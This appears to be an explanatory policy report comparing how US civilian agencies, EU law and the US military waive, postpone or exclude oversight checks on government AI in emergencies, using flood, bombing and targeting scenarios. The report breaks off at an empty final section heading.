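# Oversight of government emergency use of AI: military and civilian rules compared

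## What emergency use means, and where civilian rules stop

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, read satellite images, screen travellers and find military targets. In the United States and the European Union, written rules require an agency to test such a system, assess the harm it could cause and have an official accept the risk before relying on it. Emergency use is government use of AI under a rule that lets an agency skip, shorten or postpone those checks because a disaster, an attack or a war makes the need urgent. Oversight of emergency use covers who may set a rule aside, who approves the use, who tests the system, who is told and who can object. Armed forces and civilian agencies handle these matters differently, and much depends on which set of rules applies to an agency.

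In the first of two invented cases, a river has burst its banks, and a civilian flood agency has a model that estimates damage to buildings from aerial photographs. The model has not had operational testing, which is testing in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. The agency uses it that night anyway, sending rescue boats where it shows the worst damage. In the United States the model would almost certainly be high-impact AI, the civilian term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The agency's chief AI officer would have to agree in writing to skip the test, report the decision to the White House budget office and, normally, publish a summary.

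Meanwhile, a combat unit loads a new target-recognition model, which marks vehicles in drone video as hostile. Nobody outside the unit has reviewed it. Who must approve the model depends on what it is attached to. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Certain weapons of this kind need senior review, which means extra approval by top officials of the US Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) before development and again before fielding. A model that only draws boxes on a screen for a soldier to act on is not an autonomous weapon system, so the military's other procedures determine who must approve it. The civilian rules that would bring the flood model to public notice do not apply to the target-recognition model.

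Both models sort objects in pictures taken from the air. They could share most of their code.

### Three ways past a check

An official can waive a rule, in which case the test or assessment may never take place. An official can also keep the rule but postpone the approval until after use begins, as the EU AI Act allows when police or civil protection authorities urgently need certain systems. Postponement is only as good as the after-the-fact review, which is a mandatory examination of the urgent use by a set deadline after the use begins or ends. Without the deadline, no one has to examine the use while it can still be stopped.

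The remaining way is to act on the supplier. A government can compel a company to provide or change a system, or it can exclude the company. In the United States, it can exclude a company through a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, which lets agencies bar its products. These powers belong with the waiver and the late approval because they change, under time pressure, which AI a government uses and on whose terms.

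Any of these can happen entirely inside one agency. External review means examination by a body that does not answer to the agency using the AI, such as a court, legislature, auditor or outside evaluator. Such a body usually needs a document to start from, and whether one exists depends on how the agency came to be free of the rule.

### Waivers, derogations and exclusions

A waiver is a decision by a named official to excuse an agency, in a particular case, from a rule that applies to it. A derogation is a temporary, declared departure from a legal duty, allowed by the law that sets the duty. An exclusion is a clause that keeps a whole field, such as defence, outside a rule, so nobody in that field needs a waiver.

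Human-rights treaties contain the best-known derogation clauses. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, a state may depart from its duties only in an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It may go no further than the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why, and notify them again when the departure ends. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar, but it names war as well as other public emergencies, and states must notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation behind the convention.

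Neither treaty lets governments derogate from the bans on torture and slavery, even in an emergency. Both also protect the right to life from derogation, though the European treaty makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. Neither gives privacy this protection, so a government could in principle derogate from the right to privacy to run an AI system that tracks people's movements during an attack. It would have to declare the derogation, limit it to what the attack strictly required and end it afterwards.

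A state does not always need to derogate from a human rights treaty when it invokes national security. The major treaties already include national security among the legitimate grounds for restricting certain rights, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out. The restriction must have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. So even without a declared emergency, the state has to give reasons for the restriction, and someone can contest them.

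Under an exclusion, no official makes a decision, so there is no name, date or stated reason to record. An auditor will find no waivers in an excluded field, but that doesn't show whether its systems have been fully tested or not tested at all.

This contrast between waivers and exclusions has limits. A waiver leaves only the records its rule requires, which may be very few if officials can waive requirements without reporting it. An excluded field may still be covered by another rule with its own record-keeping requirements. Both situations occur in American practice.

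### Three scope clauses

The EU AI Act of 2024, the Union's general law on AI, does not apply to AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor that runs a model solely for a spy agency but does not cover everything an army does with AI. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a system that also has even one civilian purpose is not exempt. A companion clause, recorded in an EU proposal text on EU Monitor, also excludes AI output used in the Union only for such purposes.

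The lawmakers gave their reasons in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. They wrote that the EU's founding treaty justifies the exclusion and that member states' defence policy is subject to public international law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), argued that Article 2(3) may conflict with case law that ranks above the Act, and that a future judgment could narrow it. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may invoke the national security exception only for purely governmental practices that involve no private actor, whereas Article 2(3) also covers private actors.

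The second clause is in Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. A state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", in the words of the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), and matters relating to national defence are excluded entirely. Here too, the exemptions depend on the purpose of the activity, regardless of who carries it out, but "related to" is broader than "exclusively for". The drafters took the wording of the defence exemption from the organisation's founding statute, which has always kept defence outside its remit, so the exemption does not reflect a judgment about AI.

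Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called the national security clause a blanket exemption, and SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* attributed the carve-outs to the need to satisfy many nations at once. The Council of Europe described a narrower exception in its explanatory report, though much of this reassurance is weak because the report opens by stating that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. According to the report, the exception covers only activities that actually relate to national security. Ordinary policing stays within the convention, as do dual-use systems insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. The report adds that security activities must still comply with international human rights law. Vogiatzoglou found the carve-out hard to justify because the European Convention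 on Human Rights, which binds the Council of Europe's members, has no national security exclusion.

For now the clause has little practical effect. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and the database gave no date for its entry into force.

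In the United States, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets out where the civilian rules stop. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. Its requirements do not apply to AI that an agency runs "as a component of a National Security System", meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar missions.

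The statutory definition is more specific. According to Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), it covers systems whose function involves intelligence, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, and any system protected at all times by special procedures for classified information. Congress excluded routine administrative and business systems, such as payroll and finance, from the mission-critical group only, so a payroll system protected at all times by those classification procedures would still be a national security system.

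Whether M-25-21 applies depends on the AI system, regardless of whether its user is military or civilian. The memorandum's definition of an agency expressly includes the military departments. Its rules cover an AI tool that handles ordinary army payroll. They exclude an AI component of an intelligence database, even at a mainly civilian department.

Besides this main division, OMB made some exemptions that depend on which agency uses the AI. They appear in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI laws and policies. Elements of the Intelligence Community need not follow the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, even outside national security systems. Neither they nor the Defense Department must take part in the annual inventory of AI uses that other agencies compile and publish. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also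 exempts both from a form on which agencies certify their use of certain common commercial AI. A Defense Department model that ranks patients in a military hospital may therefore need the same testing as a civilian one but appear on no public list. A waiver for the model would in principle still require a published summary, but readers would have no inventory to check it against.

When OMB issued the predecessor to M-25-21 in 2024, members of the public objected that it left out national security systems, and OMB (2024) answered that it lacked the authority to include them. President Biden's executive order on AI had directed that the guidance should not apply to such systems and that a separate national security memorandum should cover them. Under the resulting framework, AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), every federal use of AI would, on paper, fall under one policy or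 the other. The framework also required the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to publish an unclassified count of waivers each year. In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the framework's parent memorandum and associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders a replacement policy consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

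### A military model lent to police

Tests based on purpose and tests based on the system both classify a missile as military and a benefits office as civilian. They give different answers when a model, a unit or an agency moves between military and civilian roles.

Police and armed forces already develop AI together. The FBI has worked with the Defense Department on tools that could identify people in video from street cameras and drones, according to *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security critique that followed Biden's order. Suppose the military lends such a model to a police force after a bombing. The EU AI Act would then apply to the police use, because the model's purposes would no longer be exclusively military, but not to the army's own use. Under Recital 24, anyone who uses a military system for policing, even temporarily, must ensure that it complies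 with the Act.

The police might reply that a bombing is a matter of national security. The Court of Justice has tried to distinguish national security from public security. A threat to national security is grave and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime. Vogiatzoglou objects in Verfassungsblog that developers cannot know, when they put a model on the market, which kind of threat it will be used against, and that no one can name the day on which a grave threat becomes a general risk. The Council of Europe convention has the same weakness, because it covers policing only to the extent that national security is not at stake.

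In the United States, whether the civilian rules apply depends on where the software runs. If a federal police agency installs a copy on its own ordinary network, M-25-21 applies. If its officers send pictures to the military's system and receive names back, the AI is arguably still a component of a national security system, so the civilian safeguards would not apply, even though the person facing arrest is the same. The memorandum doesn't cover a city police force in either case, because OMB addresses it only to federal agencies.

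### Troops in disaster relief

While the AI Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022) asked whether the military exclusion would cover work that needs no lethal force, such as peacekeeping, conflict prevention and post-war stabilisation. Flood relief by soldiers raises the same doubt, and the final Act does not define "military purposes". Recital 24 gives humanitarian purposes as an example of a use that brings a military system back into scope, so the better reading is that the Act applies when troops use a damage-mapping model to find stranded families. A defence ministry could still argue that anything its forces do under orders has a military purpose. The recital would not settle that argument by itself, because it is an aid to interpretation.

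M-25-21 suggests the opposite. A military command-and-control system is a national security system regardless of the mission. If soldiers run the flood model from the opening example on that system, no civilian rule requires a waiver, though the flood agency would need one to run the same model on the same photographs. The civilian rules probably do cover soldiers who plan food deliveries with an office AI tool on an unclassified business network, even during a war.

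### A border agency with both roles

Some agencies permanently hold both civilian and national security roles. The US Department of Homeland Security runs border control, immigration enforcement and disaster relief, and it also has intelligence arms. Just Security described the department's Automated Targeting System, which uses secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny, and argued that the national security exclusion freed significant parts of the department from baseline tests for accuracy and bias. It accepted that security agencies might need some departures from the common rules, but argued that these should be narrow, transparent and justified one by one, which amounts to replacing the exclusion with waivers. In Europe, civil society groups similarly feared that governments would invoke national security to cover ordinary border management.

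Homeland Security closed the gap for itself. CDO Magazine reported that the department's 2025 AI directive covered all of its AI applications, including those in its intelligence elements and national security systems. The updated directive, which took effect in September 2026, kept broadly the same scope. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the directive, even the list of prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the officer can do so without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without notice to Congress or the public, and without an end date.

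The department would presumably answer that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. That condition has some force for high-impact AI in its civilian work, because M-25-21 still requires a record and a report to OMB. It has much less force for AI inside a national security system, where M-25-21 does not apply and only the department's own directive held the AI to a written standard. Unless the policy that NSPM-11 orders fills this gap, a waiver there can be nearly as invisible as an exclusion.

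In September 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and flag possible crime in advance. Asked about AI in that work, a spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would check whether any such use complied with the directive. The directive still bans improper large-scale surveillance, but one official can now lift the ban.

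### A commercial model that serves both sides

If a company sells the same AI model to a flood agency and an army, the model must comply with the EU's AI Act because its purposes are mixed. To make the military version exempt, the supplier must in effect build a second system. Vogiatzoglou predicted on Verfassungsblog that this would often not pay, because useful AI tends to start with commercial providers and security agencies lack the money to develop their own, and that the exclusion might therefore matter less in practice than in politics. The argument is plausible for products that an army buys off the shelf but weaker for those that a supplier adapts, because the exclusion in Article 2(3) applies to systems "with or without modification", and adapting an existing model for a single military customer costs far less than building one from nothing. Even then, data protection law may still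 apply, for instance where the personal data originally came from an internet provider.

M-25-21 applies to each agency's use of AI, and only to the part of an information system that relies on it. American rules attach no status to the model itself. Civilian rules require testing and an impact assessment when the flood agency uses a model to rank rescues, but not when a contractor runs the same model for the army inside a targeting system. Using a contractor doesn't change this, because NIST's definition of a *national security system* includes systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf. A supplier may therefore know that its model failed a civilian test last month, while civilian rules don't require the army unit now relying on the model to ask about its test results.

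## How civilian agencies set AI rules aside in an emergency

The flood agency's damage model falls under Section 4 of M-25-21, which governs high-impact AI, because OMB presumes that AI used in the safety-critical work of emergency services is high-impact. An agency that uses such a model must follow seven minimum practices. Before deployment, it must test the model in a way that reflects real-world results and complete an impact assessment. During use, it must monitor performance, train operators, keep suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public.

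Most of these duties depend on circumstances. Agencies must provide appeals "when appropriate" and monitoring "where feasible". The test and the impact assessment have no such qualifier and must be completed before anyone relies on the model, so these are the duties an agency in a hurry needs to set aside.

The assessment covers the model's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its cost, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the model must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all seven practices. If a high-impact use does not meet them, the agency must safely discontinue it.

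### The waiver

M-25-21 has no emergency clause. Agencies follow the same procedure for a flood, a cyberattack or a shortage of reviewers. The agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application. To do so, the officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in that setting, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must coordinate with "other relevant officials", whom the memorandum does not identify, and may not delegate the decision.

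The waiver process is poorly suited to a sudden flood at night, because one particular official must first assess the risks of an untested model in writing. The memorandum does not provide for approval by telephone or a signature the next morning. A well-prepared agency would draft the waiver months earlier and include conditions on where crews may use the model. Without that preparation, an agency would probably use the model first and complete the waiver afterward, which the memorandum does not allow.

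Under the safety ground, an agency has to judge whether sending boats by guesswork is more dangerous than sending them by an untested model. That is a sensible comparison, but the agency has skipped the test that would have shown how dangerous the model is. The operations ground is much looser. OMB defined neither "critical agency operations" nor "unacceptable impediment", and neither phrase refers to time, so an agency could try to justify a waiver by pointing to a backlog of benefit claims. Agencies can narrow this ground themselves. The National Archives, according to National Law Review, lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", but M-25-21 does not require other agencies to do the same.

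Chief AI officers also have conflicting roles, because M-25-21 gives them the job of promoting AI adoption in their agencies and makes them the only people who can excuse a system from the memo's safeguards. For example, under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the government's personnel office (OPM), an agency that wants to use high-impact AI in hiring without one of these safeguards submits a request to its own chief AI officer. This officer knows the system, signs personally and can decide in hours, which is a good argument for the arrangement on the first night of a flood. The argument is poor by the third month, when someone outside the agency could easily have looked at the case.

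An agency's chief AI officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, including its scope, the justification and the supporting evidence. The agency also keeps a central list of waivers. The procedure gives OMB no role in approving or refusing them. Most floods last less than 30 days, so OMB may not receive the report until the emergency is over.

The public is the last to learn of a waiver. OMB's reporting instructions for 2025 required agencies to post a summary of each active waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. Neither those instructions nor the memorandum sets a number of days for publishing a waiver granted after that date. If an agency leaves an AI use out of its public inventory, it need only publish how many of its uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. A reader might learn that an unnamed system lacks two safeguards,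 but not which two or why. OMB forbids agencies to withhold a use to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment, but each agency judges its own compliance. Even a full summary would give a flood victim little to act on, because the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

A waiver under M-25-21 has no end date. The chief AI officer must certify each year that it remains valid, with no limit on the number of renewals. The officer must also reassess the waiver if the conditions of use change significantly, and may revoke it at any time. The end of a flood ought to count as a significant change, but the same officer who granted the waiver decides whether it does.

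According to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, some of the emergency powers in American counterterrorism laws passed after the attacks of September 2001 were meant to be temporary, but reauthorisation and agency practice made key parts of them permanent. The comparison with the AI waiver is imperfect because the waiver is easier to extend. A single official can extend it by signing a certificate, whereas Congress had to vote to extend the counterterrorism powers.

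### What agencies have recorded

Before M-25-21, agencies could ask OMB for more time to comply. By 16 December 2024 they had identified 227 uses of AI that affected rights or safety, the categories used before "high-impact". OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them, according to the federal government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Agencies most often wanted the time to arrange independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and finish impact assessments. They seem to have asked because they were not ready, more than because they faced a crisis.

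The Department of Homeland Security did better than most. It had 29 such uses in operation. DHS (2024) reported that 24 already complied, that OMB had approved short extensions for the other five, and that none had needed a waiver.

M-25-21 contains no extension procedure, which might lead agencies to issue more waivers. They also have more AI uses that could be candidates for one. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, roughly double the 1,757 that Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives for 2024. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from OMB's data file, counts 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact: 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 114 at Justice, 55 at Homeland Security and the rest in small numbers at other agencies.

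Yet there are almost no waivers. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop reporters contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. They found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories and that a few listed the option without using it. The one waiver they described, from the Energy Department, exempts a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had classed it as not high-impact, and M-25-21 did not require the review for such tools.

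Agencies can post waiver summaries elsewhere on their websites, so the true number may be higher. But FedScoop's account includes no waiver for a disaster or an attack, so agencies seem to have rarely used the procedure in the emergencies that would best justify it.

### Getting out without a waiver

Waivers may be rare partly because some agencies are complying with the rules. Veterans Affairs, for example, filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of operation, at least on paper. But the inventories also show agencies setting the rules aside in ways that require less explanation than a waiver.

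The easiest way to set the rules aside is to decide that a system is not high-impact. An official sends the chief AI officer a written note, and OMB sees the decision only if it asks. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) reported that agencies had done this for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory that OMB's list presumes to be high-impact. Many of these agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for any decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this is very hard to judge when software informs a human, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

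Some of these decisions look reasonable. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which do not appear to have been deciding anyone's rights. Others are more doubtful. Homeland Security had 46 such uses in January 2026, including a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that the output was only address data and not a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Customs and Border Protection later downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard entries it had already completed. Agencies are supposed to publish a justification for each of these determinations, as they are for waivers.

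The flood agency could try the same argument, since a dispatcher makes the final decision on where each boat goes. M-25-21 partly answers this by stating that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. If the dispatcher simply follows the model's list in order, the model is the principal basis for the decision, even if the dispatcher formally makes it.

An agency can also call the use a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". A pilot is more attractive than a waiver to a flood agency that needs to act quickly, because OMB did not define how small or short a pilot must be, and a pilot requires no written finding about risk or report within 30 days.

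Homeland Security's inventory shows how loosely agencies can apply the "pilot" label. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. The earlier inventory also listed as a pilot the Coast Guard's high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water, a real system similar to the flood model. The update showed that the tool had been operational since September 2024 and that the Coast Guard had now retired it.

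Finally, an agency can miss the deadline and keep using the AI. ICE agents have used Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. In January 2026 the agency had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and it had no fail-safe or appeal process. FedScoop reported that the app was still in use just after the April deadline, and Homeland Security did not publish an updated inventory until July. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened in the months between. The department may have completed the work on time and published it late, but outsiders cannot tell, which is itself a fault.

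The outside register lists no information about testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact systems, but many of those blanks are legitimate because OMB requires the answers only for fully deployed systems. The answers that agencies did give are more informative. Agencies answered the question about appeals for 128 systems and reported an established process for only 16 of them.

Some AI systems are missing from the public inventory, so the public has no reason to look for any waivers covering them. According to records released through litigation and cited by Mackler, ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23. Mackler also cited Homeland Security's inspector general, who found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI systems met the required practices.

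### Live facial recognition before permission

The EU's AI Act takes the decision away from the agency that wants to use the system. Article 5 prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means comparing the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the three exceptions as narrow. Police may use it to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious offences. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and it may choose not to.

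Normally a court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must approve each use in advance. Under Article 5(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it may approve a use only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate. In "a duly justified situation of urgency" the police may begin without approval, as long as they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours.

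The recitals define urgency far more narrowly than M-25-21 defines its grounds. A situation is urgent only when it was effectively and objectively impossible for the police to get permission before starting. The European Commission's *Recital 35* adds that they should keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they could not apply earlier. Because recitals are not binding, much depends on how strictly national judges read them. In urgent cases, police may postpone registering the system in the EU's database, but they must already have assessed its effects on fundamental rights, so a force that has not prepared for live facial recognition cannot lawfully start using it at short notice.

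### Thirty hours at a railway station

Suppose a national law permits police to match faces on live camera feeds, and a police force receives a credible warning of a bomb attack on a railway station. At hour 0, it connects the station's cameras to a face-matching system and a watchlist of suspects before any judge has seen the case. The police may lawfully start the system this way if the warning left no time to find a judge.

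If police start using biometric identification cameras in an emergency and apply for authorisation 20 hours later, they have met the 24-hour limit in Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act. But they must also apply without undue delay, so a judge may well ask why they didn't apply sooner. The police can keep using the cameras while they wait for a decision. Article 5(3) sets no deadline for that decision, so unless national law does, a slow court gives them more time to use the cameras without authorisation.

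If the judge refuses authorisation at hour 30, perhaps because the warning was too vague or the watchlist included people with no connection to it, the matching must stop at once. The force must delete the faces that the system captured and every result it produced, including the alerts and any list of who passed which camera. It may keep material that it acquired lawfully under another law, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*. That would cover the original photographs on the watchlist and, arguably, the station's ordinary security recordings. Police could later run face-matching software over those recordings, and the Act's separate permission rule for such searches does not apply until December 2027.

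Suppose that 100,000 people walked past the cameras in those thirty hours and the system wrongly flagged one in 10,000, producing ten false alerts. The Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match, so an officer would need something more before making an arrest. But an officer needs much less to stop and question someone than to arrest them. One traveller might miss the last train home, another might be led away in front of a colleague, and a third might turn out to have an unrelated immigration problem that the police would never otherwise have found. Deleting the data afterwards would not reverse any of these effects. Article 5(3) does not settle whether the police may use what they learned from a stop prompted by a match, so national criminal procedure has to.

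Deletion can make matters worse for the person stopped, because the police must destroy the alert that would prove the match was wrong. Only the application, the refusal and any notes the officers made survive, and Article 5(3) does not require the police to tell the ten people that they were stopped because of a match. A better rule would seal the records of anyone officers had acted against until that person had had a chance to complain.

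Even so, unlike the American waiver, the procedure lets someone outside the agency refuse, and a refusal has consequences within the hour. It is also in force. Holistic AI's *Article 113* states that Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, except for new prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

### High-risk systems before their assessment

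The EU AI Act classes AI that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services as high-risk. A high-risk system must normally pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service, in which the provider, sometimes with an outside body, shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A European flood agency would need Article 46 to use such a system before it had been assessed.

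As adopted in 2024, Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national market surveillance authority, which regulates products, allow a specific AI system into service before its conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission is temporary, and the assessment continues in the meantime. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may use the system without permission, provided they request it during or after the use "without undue delay". Article 46 sets no 24-hour deadline for this request. If the regulator refuses, the agency must stop using the system immediately and discard its results and outputs.

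The regulator may agree only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The article therefore postpones the procedure but not the requirements, whereas an American waiver can remove a requirement. This condition is hard to meet because an agency takes the urgent route when nobody has finished checking the system, and the regulator might have to decide on little more than the supplier's own documents. The regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. The notice omits sensitive details of police operations.

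None of this has much effect yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers and users must do. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including emergency dispatch and much police work, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

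Article 46 of the EU AI Act is in a later section that lawmakers did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the duties it allows exceptions to do not bind anyone until December 2027. Until then, a European flood agency can send out boats based on an untested model's output without seeking permission under the Act, before or afterwards, while its American counterpart needs a signed waiver.

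## How armed forces speed up or waive approval of AI

In an emergency, one US Defense Department official can waive the senior review that certain autonomous weapons otherwise need. The waiver is part of Directive 3000.09, which governs the approval of weapons that can choose their own targets. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban any type of weapon. It requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

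### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, however much software guides it there. A missile sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

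Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review unless they have a mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The directive also exempts from this review autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, and those that defend deployed drones. An operator must supervise these defensive weapons, and they may engage only materiel (equipment, not people). The directive also exempts weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by disabling a drone's electronics. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

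The defensive exemptions already cover much of what the department now most wants to buy quickly. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In November he issued a corrected copy, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent 2026) described as an attempt to reform the department's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons. A gun that shoots down drones over an airbase while an operator watches needs no senior review, so most of the delay presumably comes from ordinary procurement.

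The directive requires the department's acquisition chief to make sure that officials document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Nobody has to publish the document, but an auditor with the right clearance could ask for it.

The combat unit's target-recognition model, which marks vehicles as hostile, does not need senior review, for one of two reasons. If it is part of a weapon, it makes that weapon semi-autonomous at most, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous includes software that points out possible targets but leaves the decision to strike to an operator. If it runs on an analyst's screen and is not part of a weapon, the directive does not apply. Yet a vehicle wrongly marked as hostile could be struck in either case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed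 treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much more targeting software under the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favored updating the existing definitions instead.

### Two approvals and one waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official. A working group supports them, with members from their offices, the department's lawyers, its AI office and its operational testing office. The directive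 does not include anyone from outside the government among the approving officials or in the working group.

At the first review, the officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgement, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps failures rare and limited. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. The officials also need to see a test plan, a plan for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

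Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that tests have assessed how it performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that tries to defeat it, and have shown that engineers can reprogramme it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training and a clear way to switch functions on and off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the data or surroundings that could cause a failure, and lawyers must have finished their review.

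These standards leave much to judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the government has described "appropriate" human judgement as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the setting. Minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no number for an acceptable level. Much of the protection therefore comes from having three senior people with different jobs review the evidence and sign off on it.

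In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, to waive them. The one-sentence provision does not define urgent military need or require a written finding, an end date or a later review. It also does not specify whether a waiver may cover a single weapon or a whole class. The civilian waiver in M-25-21, by contrast, requires a written risk assessment and a report. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the military waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. Congress has since required the department to notify lawmakers of any waiver under the directive.

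### A loitering munition by both routes

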